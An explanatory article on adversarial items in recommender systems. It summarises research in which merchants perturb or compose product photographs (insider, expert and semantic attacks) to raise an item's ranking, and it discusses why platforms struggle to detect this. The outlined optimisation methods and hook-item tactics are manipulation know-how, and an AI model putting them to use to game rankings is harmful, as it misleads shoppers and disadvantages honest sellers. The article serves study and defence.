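# Adversarial items from outside sources in the collections that recommender systems draw on

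## How a recommender uses its item collection

A recommender system is software that selects, from a large collection of items, the few that a particular person will see, such as products in an online shop, videos in a feed or second-hand coats on a resale site. Merchants, creators and private sellers, rather than the system's owner, supply most of these items and upload the photographs, titles and descriptions that represent them in the system. In the Radboud University dissertation *Perspectives on Adversarial Machine Learning in Intelligent Information Systems*, Liu (2025) calls such a store of items and their content the background collection.

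Because an item's content affects its rank, suppliers have a reason to design that content to rank well. An adversarial item has an image, text or video designed to make the recommender rank it incorrectly, usually higher than it deserves. The same item with unmanipulated content is a cooperative item. A supplier can upload an adversarial item without fake accounts or access to the owner's machines, because the platform already invites suppliers to upload content. Whether the item gains anything depends on the steps between upload and display.

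### From the collection to a top-N list

A large platform cannot run its most accurate model over every item for every visitor and still answer quickly, so it works in stages. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a division already classic in information retrieval, in which one model generates candidates and another ranks them. According to *推荐系统概览*, Google's introductory page for developers, YouTube's candidate generator can cut billions of videos to hundreds or thousands. A second, more precise model scores those candidates and selects roughly ten to display, and a re-ranking step then makes adjustments, such as removing items that the user has explicitly disliked. The result is a top-N list, where N is the number of places in the list.

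Industrial systems often have more than two stages. *TGR* (2026) describes a cascade of retrieval, pre-ranking, ranking and reranking as the common design of the past decade. Each stage applies a more sophisticated model to fewer items than the one before, which *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) explains as a way to balance accuracy against speed. Among newer designs, *OneTrans-V2* (2026) keeps the stages but runs them as tasks of a single neural network, whereas OneRec replaces the cascade with one model that generates recommendations directly. Where the stages remain, an item has to pass all of them, so an advantage in the final ranking doesn't help an item that the candidate generator has left out.

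### Embeddings and scores

The system represents each item and each user as an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that the closeness of two lists, or a product of them, can serve as a score for how well the item suits the user. An encoder, usually a neural network, turns an image, text or video into an embedding. The user's embedding summarises a history of clicks, purchases or views. Real embeddings are long; two of the recommenders in Liu's experiments used 100 numbers per item.

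A common scoring rule is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Covers and Titles*, write the score of item i for user u as

s(u, i) = ⟨h(u), z_i⟩

where h(u) is the embedding of the user's history and z_i is the embedding of the item.

For example, if embeddings have only two numbers and a user's embedding is (2, 1), item A at (0.6, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.4. Item B, at (0.3, 0.5), scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and a newly uploaded item at (0.2, 0.4) scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If the recommender shows only the two highest-scoring items, the user does not see the new one. An edit to the new item's photograph that moved its embedding to (0.6, 0.4) would raise its score to 1.6 and put it first, even though the product had not changed.

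The dot product depends on an embedding's length as well as its direction. Doubling the new item's embedding to (0.4, 0.8) doubles its score to 1.6, which again puts it in first place. Cosine similarity, an alternative that compares only the angle between two embeddings, would not change. According to Google's *Candidate generation overview*, the dot product tends to favour items that occur frequently because it takes length into account. Other systems use distance. AlexRank, a recommender that Liu tested, ranks items by the average distance between their image features and those of everything the user has interacted with, nearest first. Under any of these rules, a supplier who can alter an item's embedding can change its rank.

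### Cold start

Much of recommendation relies on collaborative filtering, which infers what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra (2020), in *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems*, call it the mainstream of recommendation research in both universities and industry. It has no behaviour to draw on for a cold item, which is a new item with no clicks, purchases or ratings. *Telepath* (2017) gives the example of YouTube's earlier design, which learned a separate embedding for each video and gave every unseen video an embedding of zeros. Under a dot product, such a video scores zero for every user, so the system has no basis for preferring one new upload to another.

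A new, or "cold", item has no interactions to learn from, so recommenders use its content instead. According to Wang and colleagues, short-video platforms start ranking an upload before anyone has watched it. Vision-language encoders, which are networks trained to relate pictures and words, convert the cover, title and frames into numbers, and another network maps these numbers to the item's embedding. Liu describes a similar arrangement for shops, where a recommender called VBPR adds two terms, one based on embeddings learned from interactions and the other on features of the item's image. For a cold item, the personal part of the score therefore depends on the image. The newest methods go beyond the item's own content. *Cold-Start Recommendation towards the Era of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) traces a progression from content features, through graph relations and domain information,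 to the general knowledge held in language models.

Cold items are common. The Amazon men's clothing data that Liu used contain 110,636 items and 254,870 interactions, a little over two per item. Tradesy.com, a second-hand clothing site, has 326,393 items and about two interactions per item. Many of its items are also one-offs, so they have little chance of building up an interaction history.

A cold item's rank depends on content that the supplier provided, which is a problem for the owner. Wang and colleagues separate a video's packaging (its cover image, title and hashtags) from its body, and observe that packaging is the easiest part to change, since a supplier can add a caption to the cover without altering the video. Liu notes that an owner could prevent later manipulation simply by forbidding merchants to replace an item's images once interactions start to accumulate, but that every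 item starts out cold, so the first upload remains the supplier's best opportunity.

Liu's experiments, first published with Martha Larson in 2021, focus on that opportunity. For each user, a model trained only on interactions picks 1,000 candidates. Liu and Larson add one ordinary test item and one cold item, and a ranker that uses images then orders all 1,002. They insert the cold item by hand because, they say, platforms add a certain number of new items to people's lists so that these can start to collect clicks. The adversarial item therefore skips candidate selection, but its final ranking is harder because it competes with 1,000 items that a personalised model has already selected for that user.

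### Where outside data enters

Liu identifies four points at which outside data can enter an information system. The background collection contains the items the system may show. Training data shape the models that produce the embeddings. User profiles hold the media and history a person has accumulated. Queries and other interactions arrive while the person is using the system. Liu examines training data, profiles and queries from the user's side, as places where people might alter their own data to protect their privacy. Adversarial items enter through the background collection, the only entry point he examines as a security problem for the owner.

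An adversarial item can cause errors without corrupting the model. Poisoning alters training data so that a model learns something wrong, while evasion leaves the trained model unchanged and gives it an input on which it errs. Liu's adversarial images work by evasion, since the cold items were not used in training and the trained model errs when it ranks them.

An older way to promote an item is to fake user interest in it without changing its content. In profile injection, also called shilling, an attacker creates fake users whose ratings or clicks favour the item. O'Mahony and colleagues had already shown that injected users could push predicted ratings up or down. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, then tested the idea on ratings by 7,463 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Against one widely used algorithm, adding 100 fake users who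 rated all other films close to their averages made the target films appear in users' top 40 nineteen times as often. A second algorithm was much more resistant. Such attacks can require many accounts. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, report that attackers usually need fake accounts equal to at least 1% of a platform's users, or 10,000 on a platform of a million, but that their own method has a noticeable effect with 0.05%, or 500. The supplier of an adversarial item needs only one ordinary seller's account, and can act before any user has interacted with the item.

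### Measuring promotion and its side effects

An item's hit rate, written HR@N, is the share of users who have the item in their top N recommendations. Its prediction shift is its score for each user after the attack minus its score before, averaged over all users. Experimenters usually average both measures again over a set of test items.

Adding a second user, with the embedding (0, 3), to the earlier example shows how the two measures can part.

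| Item | Embedding | Score for user (2, 1) | Score for user (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| B | (0.3, 0.5) | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Cold item, cooperative | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Cold item, weak edit | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cold item, strong edit | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The strong edit adds 0.8 to the cold item's score for one user and nothing for the other, which gives a prediction shift of 0.4. It also raises the item's HR@1 from 0 to 0.5. The weak edit produces a prediction shift of 0.2 but no hits, because item A still ranks first for the first user and item B still ranks first for the second.

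Lam and Riedl argued for judging attacks by which items reach the recommendation list, since a changed score for the 500th item matters little to someone who looks at ten. In their logs of 137,991 MovieLens searches for recommendations, the median search ended within the first 40 items. In one case, fake users with random ratings moved the more resistant algorithm's predictions by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, yet the target films' presence in the top 40 more than doubled. Liu also cautions that prediction shifts are comparable only within the same recommender and the same data.

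In Liu's Amazon data, which cover 34,244 users, an increase of 0.01 in HR@5 puts an item in the top five for about 340 more users. A cooperative cold item starts with an HR@5 between 0.0010 and 0.0017, depending on the recommender, which is equivalent to roughly 34 to 58 users. Wang and colleagues report how many percentile points an item climbs in the whole catalogue, along with its "reach", the share of a target group with the item in their top 500. Reach is not directly comparable with HR@5 because a place in the top 500 is a far looser standard than a place in the top five.

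Liu evaluates each attack for integrity and availability, terms from machine learning security. Integrity concerns whether the attack promotes its own item, which Liu measures by comparing the hit rate of the adversarial item with that of its cooperative version. Availability concerns whether the system still serves everyone else, which he measures by comparing the hit rates of ordinary items when the candidates include the adversarial version and when they include the cooperative one. In the small example, the strong edit also lowers item A's HR@1 from 0.5 to 0. Liu's candidate sets contain only one adversarial item at a time, so little can be inferred from his availability figures about a platform where many sellers submit adversarial items, a case he singles out for further study.

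### What the attacker knows, and how far an image may change

A white-box attack uses knowledge of the model's internals, such as its parameters or user embeddings, while a black-box attack does not. There are many degrees between the two, and Liu and Larson built an image attack for each of three: insider access to user embeddings, access to the network that extracts image features, and general knowledge of what sells. More knowledge tends to make an attack more effective. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (2020) reports higher hit rates when the attacker knew just one item in each targeted user's history than when the attack targeted the general population.

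A black-box attacker may still get feedback from the recommender. Wang and colleagues let their simulated creator test edits against the scores of 500 stand-in users, up to 200 times per target, and acknowledge that real creators can rarely do so. An attacker without such feedback can prepare the item on a surrogate model, built or obtained to stand in for the real system, and hope that the effect carries over.

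For attacks on images, researchers also state how much the picture may change. They write the altered image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the perturbation, a set of small changes to the pixels. The bound ε is the most that any single colour value may change. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an ε of 32 allows a value of 100 to become anything from 68 to 132. Liu's main tests used an ε of 32, which can leave visible traces. He also tried smaller bounds.

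The effect of a perturbation depends more on its direction than on its size. Deldjoo and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues that perturbed a recommender's parameters rather than its images. Adversarial changes cut a standard measure of ranking quality by 21.2%, while random changes cut it by 1.6%. A small ε therefore does not guarantee a small effect on rank. The ε bound also covers only limited changes to existing pixels, so it does not apply to a supplier who pastes a popular product into the photograph or writes a caption across it.

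## Why owners cannot vouch for what outsiders supply

An owner would have to judge whether the content of each upload represents the item fairly to the ranker in order to keep adversarial items out. Liu argues that owners cannot guarantee the integrity or quality of outside data. Large platforms remove a great deal of bad content, but the figures they publish mostly concern counterfeits, unsafe goods and fraud. A real merchant selling genuine shoes can pass every check for those problems and still use a photograph designed to mislead the ranker.

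### Volume

The simplest reason is size. Liu writes that e-commerce platforms are so large, and their stock changes so fast, that nobody can vet every item image by hand. In a risk assessment of its EU store, Amazon (2025) reports that its software scans billions of attempted changes to product pages every day, including new listings and edits to existing ones. If a person needed ten seconds to judge each change, one billion changes would take about 2.8 million hours, or an eight-hour day for some 347,000 people. By comparison, Amazon had thousands of people working against counterfeits, fraud and other abuse in 2024.

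There are too many items for people to inspect, but software can examine far more than people can. Amazon's transparency report for the second half of 2023 describes thousands of keyword-based algorithms and machine learning models that run continuously against the EU catalogue. They look for possible policy violations and either keep a product off the site or pass it to an investigator. These checks are therefore limited by what they look for. Amazon's 2025 assessment gives the example of scanning for keywords, text and logos that resemble registered trademarks or copyrighted work, but a photograph that a merchant takes of its own shoes may contain none of these.

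Amazon's published results have the same limit. The Star's *Amazon discloses 181 million users in EU in first store transparency report* (2023) gives an early total for removals, and a more recent Amazon summary covers 2025.

| Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 274 million actions in the EU, first half of 2023 (The Star) | Removals, on Amazon's own initiative, of content that broke its policies | Manipulative content that nobody recognised as a violation |
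| More than 99% of suspected infringing listings blocked before a brand reported them, 2024 (Amazon) | Listings that someone suspected | Listings that nobody suspected |
| Fewer than 0.0009% of products sold drew a counterfeit complaint (Amazon) | Complaints from customers about fakes | Genuine goods that ranked too high |
| More than 15 million counterfeits seized, 2025 (Amazon) | Physical goods | The content of listings |
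| Hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews blocked, 2025 (Amazon) | Text by supposed customers | Text and images by sellers |

The 99% figure measures how often Amazon finds a suspect listing before the brand does. It can't show how many bad listings remain, even for counterfeits, which brand owners have a strong reason to look for. If a store had 10,000 infringing listings, of which its software blocked 990, brands reported another 10, and 9,000 went unnoticed, the store could still report that it had blocked 99% of suspected listings before any brand complained.

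Amazon says its machine learning systems improve by learning from valid infringement notices and customer complaints, but nobody has a comparable reason to report an adversarial item. A customer who receives the shoes shown in the photograph has nothing to complain about, and Liu makes the same point about images that promote an item through what they depict. Sellers whose goods dropped a place in the ranking are unlikely to know why. The software therefore gets few examples of ranking manipulation to learn from, even if it scans many listings.

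### Identity checks and provenance records

Amazon checks new sellers extensively. Applicants must provide documents and details such as a government-issued identity card, tax information, a business licence, a bank account number and a chargeable credit card. Amazon tests the documents for forgery and looks for connections to people it has already caught. In 2021 it added a one-to-one conversation with an employee, and in 2024 it introduced a faster alternative, a live video check in which the applicant holds the identity document.

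These checks make it harder for someone to sell under a false name, or to return under a new one after Amazon has closed an account. They do little against the attacker in Liu's experiments, a merchant who could register honestly and sells real goods but wants them to rank higher. A good record may even let such a merchant do more. Amazon restricts who may create and edit the listings of protected brands, but it admits some sellers with a long or defect-free history of selling the brand's goods. A merchant who delivered genuine products on time could build that history while also designing images to influence the ranker, as long as nobody counted the images as a defect.

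An owner who knows the supplier's identity can remove the supplier's other listings or close the account after finding an adversarial item. That prospect may deter some merchants, but how much depends on how likely they think discovery is.

Provenance records describe a file rather than the person who supplied it. The best-known standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how the file originated and what edits followed. Anyone who receives the file can verify the signature and check whether the contents have changed since the signing. The record does not include why someone made an edit or why the photographer chose the subject.

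What an honest record shows would therefore depend on how the merchant made the adversarial image. If a merchant added a perturbation in an editing program, the record might show an edit, but so would the records of most product photographs, since sellers routinely crop them and correct their colours. If the merchant instead photographed the shoes next to a popular product, the file could come straight from the camera with a flawless record. A merchant can also strip the record from a file, and a missing record proves little while many honest sellers have none. An owner who accepted only signed, unedited photographs would make perturbations much harder to deliver, but would turn away many ordinary sellers and still accept the photograph of the shoes next to the popular product.

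Amazon's Transparency programme is a comparable scheme for physical goods. It puts a unique code on each unit of an enrolled product so that warehouses and customers can confirm the unit is genuine, and it has verified more than 2.5 billion units. However, a genuine product's page may still carry a photograph designed to manipulate the recommender's ranking.

### Several suppliers and later changes

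Identity checks also assume that the owner knows which supplier provided which content, which is not always easy to determine on Amazon. Amazon keeps a single page for each product, with information that can come from its own retail arm, the brand owner and various sellers. Other sellers can then add their offers to that page. A seller may therefore benefit from a photograph that someone else supplied, so penalizing whoever gains from the page could punish the wrong merchant.

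Amazon's restrictions on editing reduce this problem for brands with a registered trademark, since the rights owner is usually the best source of information about a product. The restrictions protect the page from strangers, but the rights owner can still edit it and has the most to gain from doing so, because it profits when the product ranks well.

Outside content often reaches the owner through an automatic feed. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* describes it as common for shops and media streaming sites to get images from suppliers through an API, a channel by which one program requests data from another. If the owner fetches an image again after approving it, the supplier may already have replaced it. Resellers who pass on a manufacturer's feed add another step at which content can change without the owner's knowledge.

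Liu mentions a related weakness in training data, where an attacker can alter part of a widely used data set if people who later download it don't check its integrity. The well-understood remedy for changed files is to store a copy of the approved image, or a short digital fingerprint of it, and reject any file that doesn't match. Liu's suggestion of freezing an item's images once interactions begin to accumulate would also block later changes. It would hamper merchants who experiment with images too, because the attack in *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* relies on submitting altered versions of an image and observing how the recommender responds.

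Freezing photographs after approval also stops honest sellers from correcting a mistake or showing new packaging, and each exception made for them again gives attackers a way to swap in adversarial images. Amazon allows edits and scans them. Both policies deal with changes to items the owner has already approved, so their value depends on how much the owner could verify at the first approval.

### Ordinary marketing and manipulation

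A photograph of someone wearing new shoes with a popular pair of jeans is ordinary marketing that shows shoppers what the shoes go with. Liu treats the same kind of photograph as an attack when a merchant includes the jeans because they sell well and an image encoder will then place the shoes close to them. His composite images, which combine a product with a popular one, work the same way. He expects a classifier to struggle to catch the natural versions at upload, because they are indistinguishable from cooperative images.

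If an attack requires intent, even a better classifier could not reliably identify one from the file alone. Suppose two merchants upload identical photographs of shoes and jeans. One happened to have the jeans in the studio, while the other chose them after studying which jeans appeared most often in recommendations. A program that receives only the file must classify both uploads the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them.

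Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere. An owner might find a merchant's messages to a marketing agency, or a series of uploads in which only the companion product changed. A shop that photographed kettles, gloves and garden chairs beside the same jeans would also attract suspicion. The merchant in Liu's attack model manipulates only one item at a time, which leaves little of this evidence. Liu chose that scale partly because it is the least likely to attract notice.

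Liu can ignore intent and judge photographs by their effect because he has both versions of every item, but an owner has only the version that the merchant uploaded. Even if the owner cropped out the jeans and ranked the shoes again, a lower rank would not prove manipulation. The jeans might have helped the encoder correctly recognise the shoes as casual, which is useful for matching them with buyers. The owner would need an independent estimate of the rank the shoes deserve to call the first one undeserved, and a cold item has no interactions on which to base that estimate.

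Pixel perturbations can also have an innocent purpose, although they seem easier to judge because faint noise does nothing for a shopper. Liu's dissertation describes PIRE, a method he and his colleagues developed that perturbs a photograph so that an image search system fails to match it with similar pictures. They propose it as a way for people to protect their privacy, and they expect that some of the perturbed images would end up in background collections if people used it. An owner who detected a perturbation would know that someone had altered the image to affect a machine, but might not know whether the aim was to promote a product or protect privacy.

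Owners can avoid judging a seller's intent by making rules about the form of an image. A shop can require that the main photograph show only the item for sale, or refuse any image with an artificial noise pattern. Such rules are easier to enforce and fairer, because merchants can tell in advance what they forbid. But the first rule also forbids honest outfit photographs, which help shoppers choose items such as shoes. Many owners of clothing shops may find this too great a loss, because the combination is part of what they sell.

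### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act, Regulation 2022/2065, requires marketplaces to check traders and their products in several ways. Under Article 30, a marketplace must obtain a trader's name, contact details, proof of identity and payment account before letting the trader offer anything, and must make its best efforts to assess whether the information is reliable and complete. Article 31 also requires it to make reasonable efforts to check products at random against official databases of illegal goods. But Article 8 rules out a general obligation on platforms to monitor what they store or to search actively for signs of illegal activity.

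These duties concern who is trading and whether the goods are legal. A listing for a lawful pair of shoes can satisfy both even if its photograph is manipulative. The tracing rule also covers only traders, not a private person who sells an old coat on a resale site.

The Act requires more of very large platforms, those with over 45 million users in the EU. They must assess and take measures against the systemic risks their services create, including the spread of illegal goods and harm to public health. Article 34 requires them to consider how intentional manipulation of the service affects those risks. This provision comes closest to addressing adversarial items, and it applies most clearly when the item itself is dangerous, such as when a seller manipulates the photograph of an unsafe charger.

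The European Commission has already enforced the duty to assess risk, fining the Chinese marketplace Temu €200 million in May 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), an independent testing organisation bought goods on Temu as a mystery shopper, and a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests. Many of the baby toys contained chemicals above the legal limits or had small parts that could come off and choke a child. Temu's assessment had relied on general information about online retail and seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods. The Commission also found that Temu had not properly assessed how its recommender systems and influencer promotions could spread such goods.

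The last finding makes large owners answerable for how they rank outside content. It is narrower than the size of the fine suggests, because the Commission penalised Temu for a poor risk assessment, and its published reasons do not accuse any seller of manipulating the ranker. The Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Brussels Signal, *Temu fined €200 million over sale of illegal goods*, 2026), which gives owners a financial reason to examine the risk more carefully. Temu said that it had since strengthened its risk assessment and was considering its options. A separate investigation that covers Temu's recommender systems was still open at the time of the fine (Politis, *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*, 2026).

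Amazon disputes the premise behind such cases. It argues in its risk assessment that illegal products do not create a systemic risk on large platforms, partly because harmful content in a book or film reaches only the customers who buy it, as in a physical shop. That comparison leaves out the recommender. A bookshop shows every visitor the same display table, but a recommender can show one item to many selected users, which is the kind of amplification the Temu decision concerns.

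Owners and lawmakers also disagree about who should answer for a bad product. *Amazon defends digital, product-safety rules compliance to EU lawmakers* (Tar, 2026) reports that Amazon told a European Parliament committee that manufacturers should bear the ultimate responsibility, though marketplaces should bear some. This division suits an overheating charger better than a listing with a manipulated photograph, because the manufacturer may never have seen the photograph and only the marketplace can observe how it affected the ranking.

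### Doing without outside content

In the summary of his dissertation, Liu advises owners to reconsider whether they need outside data, but he does not work out what following this advice would involve. Elsewhere he calls such data indispensable for developing systems that learn. The two statements are compatible if owners decide for each use of the data whether they need it. A shop could refuse outside sellers altogether, or accept their goods but produce the images and descriptions itself. It could also show shoppers the sellers' content but rank items on evidence that is harder to fake.

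Refusing outside sellers would be a drastic step for Amazon, which began in 1994 as a bookseller with its own stock and admitted other sellers in 2001. About two thirds of its orders are now for those sellers' products. Amazon could buy and resell some of the same goods, but it would lose many of the unusual ones and the commission it earns on each sale.

A closed catalogue would not completely shut out suppliers with a stake in the rankings. A streaming service may choose every film it licenses and still receive the artwork from the distributor, who gains when the film ranks well. The service would deal with fewer suppliers, under contracts it could enforce, and could examine each image more carefully, but the distributor's incentive would remain.

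Making its own images would give an owner more control with less loss of variety. *A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* argues that this can be impractical when a catalogue runs to millions of items, and that owners rely on suppliers for this reason. The argument is weaker for at least those owners who handle the goods themselves, since they can evidently photograph them in very large numbers. According to a recent figure from Amazon, Omniscan, a system in its warehouses that checks whether safety information is readable and in the right language, has generated sets of images for more than 12 million products. Amazon made these images to check labels, however, so they may not make anyone want to buy the products.

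The cost of photography per item depends on how many items can share the same pictures. If a set of pictures costs €5 to produce, it adds half a cent to the cost of each pair of a shoe that sells 1,000 pairs. For a second-hand coat, the full €5 falls on a single item, and together with the cost of sending the coat to a warehouse, it could exceed the profit on a cheap coat. The brand's standard photograph can't replace these pictures because it shows the coat when new, and the buyer needs to see the worn cuff on this one.

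Second-hand markets are therefore the hardest case for Liu's advice. Their one-off items rarely gather interactions, so the ranker has little to use besides the sellers' photographs. A site can require sellers to take their pictures inside its own app, against a plain background, which makes perturbations and borrowed jeans harder to introduce, but the seller still chooses the angle and the light. A consignment shop gains real control over its background collection by taking in, inspecting and photographing each coat before sale, but it can afford to do so only for coats expensive enough to cover the work.

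## Images optimised against the ranking score

A merchant who knows how a recommender computes its scores can search for changes to an item's photograph that raise the item's score. *Adversarial Item Promotion* (Liu and Larson, 2021) describes three such attacks, which differ in what the attacker knows. The insider attacker has the user embeddings, the expert attacker has the image encoder, and the semantic attacker knows only what sells.

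### The recommenders and their formulas

Liu and Larson attacked the recommenders AlexRank, VBPR and DVBPR. In the formulas below, s(u, i) is the score of item i for user u, x_i is the item's image, and f is an encoder that someone else has trained on a general collection of photographs.

AlexRank compares an item's image with the images of everything in the user's history H(u):

s(u, i) = − average over all j in H(u) of ‖f(x_i) − f(x_j)‖

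The double bars stand for distance, and the minus sign gives shorter distances higher scores. The encoder is AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlexRank uses the 2,048 numbers from one of its layers. The photograph is the only information about an item that AlexRank uses to rank it.

VBPR adds images to a collaborative-filtering model:

s(u, i) = α + β_u + β_i + γ_u · γ_i + θ_u · E f(x_i)

Here α is a constant, β_u and β_i are adjustments for the user and the item, and γ_u and γ_i are embeddings learned from interactions. In the last term, E is a table of learned weights that condenses the encoder's output to 100 numbers, and θ_u describes the user's visual taste with another 100. For a given user, α and β_u are the same for every item, so they don't affect the order. A cold item has no useful β_i or γ_i, so only the image term distinguishes it, while established items can score well on all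 three item-dependent terms.

DVBPR keeps only the image term:

s(u, i) = θ_u · g(x_i)

The owner trains the encoder g together with the rest of the recommender, so its embeddings reflect what customers chose rather than what helps a classifier tell a boot from a sandal.

VBPR and DVBPR both learn from comparisons between an item i that a user u interacted with and an item j that the user did not. Training adjusts the model to reduce −ln σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j)), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss shrinks as i's score rises relative to j's. The training examples contain only ordinary photographs, so training never exposes the model to images designed to score well.

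### The insider attack

The insider looks for the perturbation δ, within the limit ε, that gives the item the highest total score over all users:

maximise over δ: sum over all users u of s(u, x_i + δ)

In the two-number example from the first section, the users' embeddings are (2, 1) and (0, 3). The cold item starts at (0.2, 0.4), where it scores 0.8 and 1.2, a total of 2.0. A perturbation that moved it to (0.5, 0.5) would raise its score for user (2, 1) to 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5, which would rank it first, above item A's 1.4. Its score for user (0, 3) would be 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, level with item B. The total of 3.0 is higher than the 2.8 from the strong edit to (0.6, 0.4), although the strong edit scored higher for user (2, 1). An attacker who optimises over all users will accept a slightly lower score for one user to gain more for another.

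For VBPR, multiplying each user's embedding by the item's and adding up the results is the same as adding up the users' embeddings first and multiplying once. The insider therefore needs only the sum of the 34,244 user embeddings, which is a list of 100 numbers.

For DVBPR, Liu and Larson add up exp(s) instead of s. Raising a score from 0 to 1 then adds 1.7 to the sum, while raising one from 3 to 4 adds 34.5. This steers the search towards users who already score the item highly and are likely closest to having it in their top five.

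To find δ, a program runs the image through the encoder and computes the sum. It then works backwards through the network to find whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the sum, changes each value slightly in that direction, and repeats the process. As it does so, it trims any change larger than ε and keeps every colour value within the range an image can have. Finally, it rounds the values to whole numbers, because an ordinary image file cannot store fractions. Liu and Larson stopped after ten passes. Their program took about two hours to process 1,000 images on a single graphics card.

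At an ε of 4, each colour value can move by at most four steps, which is less than a sixtieth of its range. This still leaves an attacker a lot of room, because the limit applies to each value separately and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Suppose, as a simplification, that moving any one value by one step changes the score by 0.00001. Moving every value four steps in whichever direction raises the score would add about 6 to it. Moving each value four steps in a random direction would typically change the score by less than 0.02, since most of the changes would cancel out.

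Liu and Larson describe the insider case as "not particularly realistic" and use it as an upper bound on the damage. The insider needs both the user embeddings and the encoder to compute the changes. An employee who could alter the rankings directly would have no need for a doctored photograph, so the most likely insider is someone who can copy the model, or leak it to a merchant, but cannot change it. The case is an upper bound only with respect to what the attacker knows, since a longer search might have found better images.

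### The expert attack and its hook item

An outsider can't read the user embeddings but can often guess what many users like. Liu and Larson's expert chooses a hook item, which is a product that sells well, and perturbs the cold item's photograph until the encoder places it near the hook:

minimise over δ: ‖f(x_i + δ) − f(x_hook)‖

For DVBPR, the attack uses the owner's encoder g instead of f. The limit ε is the same, and the program runs for 5,000 steps. The hook doesn't need to be among a user's candidates, because the attack uses only its position in the embedding space. The attack is strongest when the expert has the same picture of the hook that the recommender uses, but another picture of that product can also work.

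The hook for the Amazon data was a pair of Levi's 501 jeans, and for Tradesy, the second-hand clothing site, it was a grey coat. Liu and Larson argue that a merchant could find such products by watching sales trends or advertising. But they chose their own hooks by looking up the most frequent items in the training data, which an outsider could not do. A merchant who has to guess might pick a less popular item.

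How realistic the expert is also depends on the recommender. Many owners build on encoders that anyone can download, and an expert attacking AlexRank or VBPR needs only one of these. DVBPR's owner trains the encoder on its own customers' behaviour and has no reason to publish it. An expert with a copy of that encoder is much closer to being an insider than the name suggests, and the expert attack gets its best results against DVBPR.

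The dot product limits what a hook can do. If the cold item's embedding moves a fraction t of the way to the hook in a straight line, its new score for any user is

(1 − t) × its old score + t × the hook's score

If item A, at (0.6, 0.2), is the hook in the small example, the cold item lies at (0.5, 0.25) after moving three quarters of the way towards it. The cold item's score for user (2, 1) rises from 0.8 to 1.25, which lifts it from third place to second. Item A stays first with 1.4, and the cold item could only tie with it even by matching it exactly. For user (0, 3), who doesn't care for item A, the cold item's score falls from 1.2 to 0.75.

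Real perturbations do not follow a straight line exactly, and some points near a hook score higher than the hook itself. Still, the formula explains why the expert depends so much on the choice of hook. The insider can search for a point that suits many users, even if no existing item lies there, while the expert must stay near an existing item and cannot tell which direction from it would raise the score.

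VBPR adds a further limit. A hook that has sold well for years may rank highly because of the terms β_i and γ_i, which the model learned from all those interactions. A cold item that copies the hook's appearance gets only the hook's image term, which may be quite ordinary.

### The semantic attack

The semantic attack also uses a hook item, but it involves no encoder or optimisation. The merchant puts the hook item in the picture, as in the earlier example of shoes photographed with popular jeans.

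Liu and Larson tested a crude version that software could apply to 1,000 items. It shrinks the hook's image, pastes it onto the right side of the product photograph, and adds a caption such as "match your jeans", so the composite looks like ordinary advertising. They did not test more natural pictures on this scale because someone would have to make each one in a studio or by careful editing. A merchant promoting a single product could feasibly do that work.

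They did make one natural picture, by cropping and rotating an image of a pair of shoes and editing it into the photograph of the jeans. On a two-dimensional map of DVBPR's embeddings for 1,000 Amazon items, the original photograph of the shoes lies among similar-looking products. The natural picture, the pasted composite and the expert's perturbed photograph all lie in a cluster related to the jeans. The map shows only one pair of shoes, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how reliably natural pictures work.

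### How far the items rose

Liu and Larson drew 1,000 cold items at random from each data set. For every user, they ranked each item among that user's candidates, first with its cooperative image and then with each adversarial one. The Amazon data has 34,244 users and the Tradesy data has 33,864, so each hit rate below is calculated from about 34 million rankings. The perturbations used an ε of 32.

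| HR@5 of the cold items | Cooperative | Insider | Expert | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, AlexRank | 0.0011 | 0.8296 | 0.0036 | 0.0017 |
| Amazon, VBPR | 0.0017 | 0.2678 | 0.0150 | 0.0027 |
| Amazon, DVBPR | 0.0010 | 0.7211 | 0.0646 | 0.0181 |
| Tradesy, AlexRank | 0.0003 | 0.9399 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |
| Tradesy, VBPR | 0.0022 | 0.0783 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |
| Tradesy, DVBPR | 0.0011 | 0.2711 | 0.0384 | 0.0005 |

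With DVBPR on the Amazon data, an average cold item starts out in the top five of about 34 users. The insider attack puts it in front of some 24,700, the expert attack 2,210 and the semantic attack 620. (Liu and Larson's own figure of 582 users for the semantic attack corresponds to the increase rather than the total.)

An item placed at random among the 1,002 in each ranking would reach the top five in 5 cases out of 1,002, an HR@5 of 0.0050. The ordinary test items, which are products the users had interacted with, reached 0.0195 with DVBPR on Amazon. The semantic attack therefore gave items that nobody had shown any interest in nearly the same hit rate as items the users had chosen, and the expert attack gave them more than three times the test items' rate.

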